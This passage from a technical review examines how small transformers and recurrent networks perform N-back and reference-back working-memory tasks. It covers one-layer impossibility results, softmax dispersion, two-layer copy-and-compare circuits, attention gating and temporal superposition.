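A trial-by-trial comparison could resolve this. Researchers could suppress the distractors on misses where the heads had produced the right output, then compare the shift in preference for "m" with the shift on non-matches without lures. This would remove the effect of the threshold and test the interference account on the errors that interference is most likely to explain.

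## Small models trained from scratch, and what can be proved about them

In a large pretrained model, researchers may examine the wrong attention heads, as probably happened with Qwen2.5-14B. A network with a single head avoids this problem because earlier letters can affect its answer only through one set of attention weights, which researchers can inspect, edit and reason about mathematically.

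Gong and Zhang trained networks of this kind in 2024, with one layer, one head and no MLP. They trained 50 networks for each N on 800 sequences of 24 letters, eight of which were matches. Attention was at first spread almost evenly over the earlier letters, then concentrated on the letter N positions back as training went on. Accuracy at a position rose along with attention to its target.

At higher N, accuracy fell and the entropy of the attention weights rose. Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one letter and highest when the weight is spread evenly. Gong and Zhang inferred that attention is harder to focus at higher N and that this might cause the drop in accuracy. But training improves both focus and accuracy, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other.

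Gong later trained the same design on far more data, up to 960,000 sequences, with new ones at every step. Performance still fell as N increased, from a d′ of 2.67 in 1-back to 2.15 in 6-back. He then analysed these 300 models (50 for each N) and found that their performance isn't limited by how precisely they locate the target.

### Why one layer can't fetch a letter and then compare it

Gong's Proposition 2 shows that a one-layer model with fixed attention weights and no residual stream can't do N-back the obvious way, by attending to the query and the target and checking whether they are the same.

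The head's output is a weighted average of one vector per letter, and the decision is the dot product of that average with *w*. Each letter *x* therefore contributes a fixed number *u*(*x*), multiplied by its attention weight. If the weight is split equally between the query and the target,

decision value = ½*u*(query) + ½*u*(target)

Suppose *u*(r) is 1 and *u*(s) is 3.

| Query | Target | Correct answer | Decision value |
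|---|---|---|---|
| r | r | match | 1 |
| s | s | match | 3 |
| r | s | no match | 2 |
| s | r | no match | 2 |

The matches and the non-matches both average 2. The two averages would be equal for any values of *u* and any fixed split of the weight, for the same reason that a linear probe can't compare two letters by itself.

Equal averages can still leave some sensitivity, since a threshold of 2.5 in this example would accept one of the two matches and neither non-match. In practice the effect is tiny. Gong replaced the attention in 720 one-layer models (the original 300 plus 420 variants) with a fixed mix of query and target, and d′ stayed within 0.07 of zero at every N.

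The comparison must therefore happen in the attention weights. In these models, an earlier letter's attention score is the sum of a content term and a position term. The content term depends on that letter and the query's letter, and the position term depends on how far away that letter is. A match changes the content term, which moves weight toward or away from the target, and the readout has to detect that shift.

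In an invented example of how this could work, the first position in the sequence adds −1 to the decision value and every later position adds +1, each multiplied by its attention weight. The first position always has an attention score of 2, while the target scores 3 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. If only these two positions compete, a match gives the target 73% of the weight and a decision value of +0.46. A non-match gives it 12% and a value of −0.76. The model gets both cases right using only how the weight is split between the positions, so the readout doesn't depend on the identity of the target's letter.

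Gong also derives a limit on how much signal such a shift can provide. Choose any fixed attention pattern, and let *A* and *B* be the average amounts by which the real attention differs from it on matches and non-matches, adding up the absolute differences over all positions. Then

difference between the average decision values ≤ *u*max × (*A* + *B*)

where *u*max is the largest contribution any letter can make. With a *u*max of 1 and shifts of 0.2 and 0.1, the two averages can be at most 0.3 apart. If attention ignores the letters altogether, both shifts are zero and the averages are equal, even for a head that locates the target perfectly.

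Edits to the trained models are consistent with this analysis. Removing the content term from the scores left d′ within 0.04 of zero. Removing the position term left it between −0.28 and −0.03, since content alone can't distinguish the target from any other repeat. Keeping only the weights on the query and the target cut d′ from 2.70 to 0.63 in 1-back and raised false alarms from 3% to 67%. These models evidently use the weight on other positions to compute the answer, like the weight on the first position in the example.

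### How far softmax limits precision

The precision account relies on the fact that positions compete for weight under softmax. Suppose the target's score is *s* and each of *K* other positions scores at least Δ less. The target's share of the weight is then at least

exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + *K* exp(*s* − Δ)) = 1 / (1 + *K*e^(−Δ))

For the last letter in a 24-letter sequence, *K* is 23. The next table shows how the guarantee weakens with more competitors.

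| Other positions (*K*) | Guaranteed weight if Δ = 3 | Guaranteed weight if Δ = 5 | Δ needed to guarantee 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 97% | 3.8 |
| 23 | 47% | 87% | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 13% | 9.1 |

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on every item must shrink toward zero as the number of items grows. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at those sizes but spread out on larger sets.

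On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the measured spread between the highest and lowest scores in each head of Gemma 2B averaged 5.69 and reached a maximum of 14.78. With these values as Δ, the most weight a head could place on one token is about 7% at the average spread and 99.8% at the widest. Dispersion can therefore be severe in long texts, but some heads can still focus on one token.

N-back differs because *K* depends on the query's position in the sequence, not on N. The last letter of a 24-letter sequence has 23 competitors in both 1-back and 6-back. Dispersion can therefore explain a decline as N grows only if something else also changes with N, such as how sharply the model distinguishes neighbouring positions.

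Gong tested this using the *position margin*, the position term at distance N minus the position term one place nearer or farther. A lure and a matching target contain the same letter, so they differ only in the position term. All else being equal, a lure gets e^(−margin) times the weight that the same letter would get at the target's position. If imprecision caused the decline, the margin should shrink as N grows, and models with larger margins should accept fewer lures.

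Neither prediction held in the 300 models. The margin was 4.5 at N = 1, 6.7 at N = 5 and 3.6 at N = 6. Its rank correlation was −0.03 with false alarms on lures and −0.05 with d′. These margins are large, since even 3.6 reduces a lure's weight to less than 3% of what the target would get. The result is good evidence that differences in precision don't explain the differences between these models, but models with much smaller margins might still show a relationship.

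The size of the change in attention to the target between match and non-match trials predicted d′ much better, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But this correlation pools models trained at different N, so some of it may reflect differences between the tasks. A correlation within each N would be more convincing.

The direction of the change also varies. At N = 1, every model attended more to the target when it matched. Only 48% did at N = 4 and 18% at N = 6, while the rest attended less to the target when it matched. Both strategies can work, because the readout can use a shift in either direction. This complicates Gong and Zhang's account, in which a model masters the task by concentrating attention on the target.

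Sharpening attention did not help these models either. With a temperature of 0.67, d′ fell from 2.70 to 2.20 in 1-back, and it also fell at N = 2 to 5. The largest gain at N = 6 was 0.06.

Gong did raise performance and flatten the decline by changing the softmax itself, using either sigmoid attention, which gives each position a weight that doesn't depend on the others, or top-*k* attention, which keeps only the highest-scoring positions. Scalable softmax, a version designed to prevent dispersion in long contexts, did not flatten the decline. Competition between positions therefore seems to play some role, but these results don't strongly support the precision account. With sigmoid attention, a match can increase the target's weight without reducing the weights of other positions, which might just make the shift easier to read.

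### Copying in one layer and comparing in the next

A second layer allows a much simpler method. A head in the first layer copies the letter from N steps earlier into the residual stream at the query's position. That position then holds both letters, and a later component can compare them.

Gong's Proposition 4 shows how the copying can work. The head computes its scores from position codes alone, with weights that give distance N the highest score. Scaling up those weights widens the gap between the score for distance N and every other score, and the size of the gap sets a minimum for the share of attention that softmax gives the target. With 23 other positions, a gap of 8 puts more than 99% of the attention on the target, whatever the letters are.

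An MLP could then make the comparison with one neuron per letter. Let *q*(r) be 1 if the query is "r" and 0 otherwise, and let *t*(r) be the same for the copied letter. The neuron for "r" computes

max(0, *q*(r) + *t*(r) − 1)

which is 1 if both letters are "r" and 0 in every other case. The sum over all twenty neurons is 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match. A lure can't affect the result, because the first layer never copied it.

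Gong's small models have no MLPs, so their second attention layer has to compare the letters. It can build a query vector from the current letter and a key vector from the copied one so that their dot product is large when the letters are the same. The two letters are now at one position, so the rest of the sequence doesn't interfere with the comparison.

The results depend heavily on how the model represents position.

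| Model | d′ across values of N |
|---|---|
| One layer, no residual stream | 2.67 falling to 2.15 |
| Two layers, learned position codes | 6.4–7.2 |
| Two layers, sinusoidal codes | 5.4–5.8 |
| Two layers, rotary codes | 4.5–5.9 |
| Two layers, one model trained on every N, with a cue giving N | 7.7–7.8 |
| Two layers, ALiBi or no position code | 1.3–1.8 |

A d′ of 6 corresponds to about one error in 740 on both matches and non-matches, so the models with suitable codes make almost no mistakes. According to Gong, the two-layer transformer that solved Xiong and colleagues' memory tasks perfectly also used rotary codes.

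ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. Among positions with the same content, the nearest always scores highest, so one head can't single out the letter two or more places back. A head with no position code has no direct information about distance. These two-layer models did worse than the one-layer models.

They also failed at N = 1, which Gong says goes beyond his prediction. The same argument may explain this failure for ALiBi, because the nearest position a head can attend to is the query's own, at distance zero, and the letter one back is always farther away.

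These scores show that two layers are enough, but they don't show that the trained models copy and then compare in the way the proposition describes. Two other papers support the general point about depth, using the copying task that induction heads perform. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to perform this task. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer construction to patterns in which the next token depends on several preceding ones.

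### Why deeper pretrained models still fail

The pretrained models that Gong tested have 6 to 48 layers, so they are easily deep enough. Having to adjust to a different N doesn't explain their failure either, because the two-layer model trained on every N adjusted to it almost perfectly.

One explanation is that predicting ordinary text rarely requires a model to track exact distances. Proposition 4 shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training on text will find them. Gong's small models could be trained on hundreds of thousands of N-back sequences, while a pretrained model gets three worked sequences in its prompt. In Pythia, 2-back sensitivity rose from chance to near its final value between training steps 1,000 and 8,000, so later training on text added little.

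Another explanation is interference from the many attention heads that pretrained models use to copy recent content in all kinds of text. Training a small model only on N-back does not favor learning such heads.

The explanations are compatible, since a model that never learned to copy from an exact distance would have to rely on heads that also bring in other letters. Training a pretrained model further on N-back and then repeating Gong's suppression experiment would help distinguish them. If the model learned the task but removing distractor content still improved its performance a lot, the interference would have to come from something other than a lack of practice.

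### Learning what to store and what to read

Whether a small transformer learns to keep distractors out depends on what its training requires. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, studied this with the *reference-back* task, which psychologists use to test how people update their working memory. The model keeps track of two registers, each of which holds one symbol. For each new symbol, it says whether the symbol is the same as the one in the named register. It then replaces the register's contents if the instruction is "Store" and leaves them alone if it is "Ignore". Here is an example:

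| Instruction | Register | New symbol | Symbol already in the register | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | 2 | 9 | different |
| Store | 1 | 5 | 5 | same |
| Store | 0 | 7 | 2 | different |
| Ignore | 0 | 2 | 7 | different |
| Store | 0 | 7 | 7 | same |

The "2" in the fourth row resembles a lure, because register 0 held a "2" until the third row replaced it. A model that accepted any symbol ever stored in the right register would get this row wrong but would still be right about 80% of the time.

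Soni and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, two heads per layer and no MLPs. To find out how the models worked, they used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes only one route between components. They changed only the key vectors or only the query vectors in an attention layer.

The keys controlled what was available for recall. Each symbol's key combined the symbol with its instruction and register. In the layer the researchers examined, keys for stored symbols received 86.8% of the attention and keys for ignored symbols received 0.4%. Replacing a stored symbol's keys with keys from a run where the instruction was "Ignore" moved attention away from that symbol every time.

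The queries controlled which register the model read. Changing the register in the query moved attention from the symbol stored in one register to the one stored in the other, but changing the instruction or the current symbol had no effect. Soni and colleagues compare these two roles to input and output gates, which theories of working memory attribute to circuits linking the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia.

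These models therefore retrieve by role, whereas the heads Gong identified in pretrained models seem to retrieve by matching the query's letter. Retrieval by role is less vulnerable to lures, because a symbol that matches the current one attracts no extra attention. The comparison must happen elsewhere, and since these models have no MLPs, Gong's argument implies that it involves an attention pattern that depends on the current symbol.

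Easier versions of the task did not produce the same gates. In one version, each register had its own set of symbols, and a separate set appeared only with "Ignore". Models could learn which symbols belonged where, and they developed neither gate. In another version, the registers still had separate symbols, but any of them could also appear with "Ignore". Models learned to control what was stored, but not which register to read.

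Soni and colleagues then tested the models on sequences that included new pairings of familiar symbols and registers.

| Training | Accuracy on new pairings | Accuracy on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols held out | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Full task, 60% held out | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Separate symbols for each register, "Ignore" shares them | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Separate symbols for each register and for "Ignore" | 88.6% | 80.8% |

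The second row is the fairest comparison for the last two, because the models in all three rows practised with far fewer symbols per register. It still shows a clear advantage for training on the full task. Oddly, the models in the last row did better on new pairings than on familiar ones, and Soni and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to gate. Of twenty models trained on the full task from different random starting weights, five scored 100% and the other fifteen scored 94% or more. Yet some of the imperfect models scored as low as 49% on the patching tests. These models must have reached high accuracy by another method, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, even among models with the same design and training data.

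Adding a third register lowered accuracy to 95.4%, and doubling the training made little difference. But models that had first learned the full two-register task passed 95% within a few rounds of training on three registers. Training first on the easy version with separate symbols helped much less. Every symbol was still in the context, so the models had difficulty learning to manage the registers, rather than storing the symbols.

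This makes lack of suitable training a more plausible reason for the pretrained models' failures, but reference-back is only loosely comparable to N-back. Reference-back labels each symbol with a register that never changes, whereas in N-back a letter's role changes at every step, from one back to two back and so on. Soni and colleagues expect similar gates to emerge in other tasks, but they did not test N-back.

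### Networks that have to carry their memory forward

A recurrent network has to store information about earlier inputs in a fixed-size vector, its *state*. Comparing recurrent networks with transformers therefore helps to separate storing items from selecting one.

Gong trained four kinds of small model on the N-back task. An LSTM, a common recurrent design, reached a d′ of at least 7.9 at every N when its state had 512 dimensions. With 32 dimensions, its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N grew, which suggests that the smaller state could not store enough. A linear recurrent unit (LRU), whose state updates linearly, also solved the task at every N with 512 dimensions, and its performance barely declined with 32.

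The other two declined even with 512 dimensions. One used linear attention, which replaces softmax with a running sum, and the other was a selective state-space model, whose d′ fell from 8.2 to 2.9. So a decline with N doesn't require softmax. Gong suggests that the decline appears in designs that retrieve by weighting content. But an LSTM's gates also depend on the input, and the large LSTM did not decline, so this can't be the whole explanation.

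Sharma and colleagues studied how a recurrent network arranges items of different ages in its state. Their networks had to output whatever input they had received *k* steps earlier. This is like N-back without the comparison. In the simplest version, the state updates as

*h*(*t*) = *W*ₓ*x*(*t*) + *W*ₕ*h*(*t* − 1)

Each step multiplies old content by *W*ₕ, so an input that is *s* steps old lies along the direction *W*ₕ^*s* *W*ₓ, which encodes the input's age. If the network needs to remember more steps than its state has dimensions, these directions must overlap, which Sharma and colleagues call *temporal superposition*.

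They distinguish two kinds of interference. In *projection interference*, an item that isn't due yet, or is no longer needed, points partly along the readout direction and changes the output. In *composition interference*, two items add up to a vector that looks like a third item that never occurred.

A network can avoid the first kind if its readout turns negative values into zero. Suppose the readout measures the first coordinate of the state. An item stored at (−1, 0.5) then produces no output, and the network can rotate it to (1, 0) when it is needed. Networks with nonlinear updates learned to keep items on the negative side until they were needed and to erase them right after use, while networks with linear updates could only let old items fade.

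The method works well only when inputs are rare. If one item is waiting at (−1, 0.5) while another is due at (1, 0), they add up to (0, 0.5), and the output is 0 instead of 1. Networks with a linear update and this kind of readout switched abruptly to a different arrangement when inputs became frequent. N-back resembles the frequent case because it presents a letter at every step, which makes it harder to keep waiting items from affecting the output.

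Longer delays also reduced how many kinds of input a small network could remember. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a network remembering *d* features for *k* steps must track *d*(*k* + 1) combinations of feature and age, or fifteen for five features and a delay of two. A network with a two-dimensional state kept all five features with no delay, three with a delay of one, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays. It dropped the other features completely, since remembering one for only part of the delay would not help.

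A transformer doesn't have this storage problem, but it could still use the same kind of solution at the query's position by placing distractors in directions that the readout ignores.

Recurrent networks trained on N-back itself also organise memories by age. Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, used pictures of objects in place of letters. The networks had to judge whether an object's location, identity or category matched that of the object one, two or three back. A classifier trained to read an object from the network's state when the object first appeared did poorly at later steps, so the networks did not keep each object's representation fixed. The same classifier worked on other objects when they first appeared. A rotation could describe how an object's representation changed as the memory aged, and the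 rotation was much the same for other objects of the same age.

When an object became relevant again, its representation moved partway back to its original form. This shift may make the object easier to compare with the new one, whose representation is still in that form. A two-layer transformer similarly brings both letters to one position before comparing them.

The networks trained to match objects on all three properties also retained the properties that the current task didn't require. Classifiers could decode these irrelevant properties with more than 85% accuracy, yet the networks performed the tasks with over 90% accuracy on objects seen from new angles. Irrelevant content can therefore remain decodable without reducing accuracy much, if the network has learned not to base its decisions on it.
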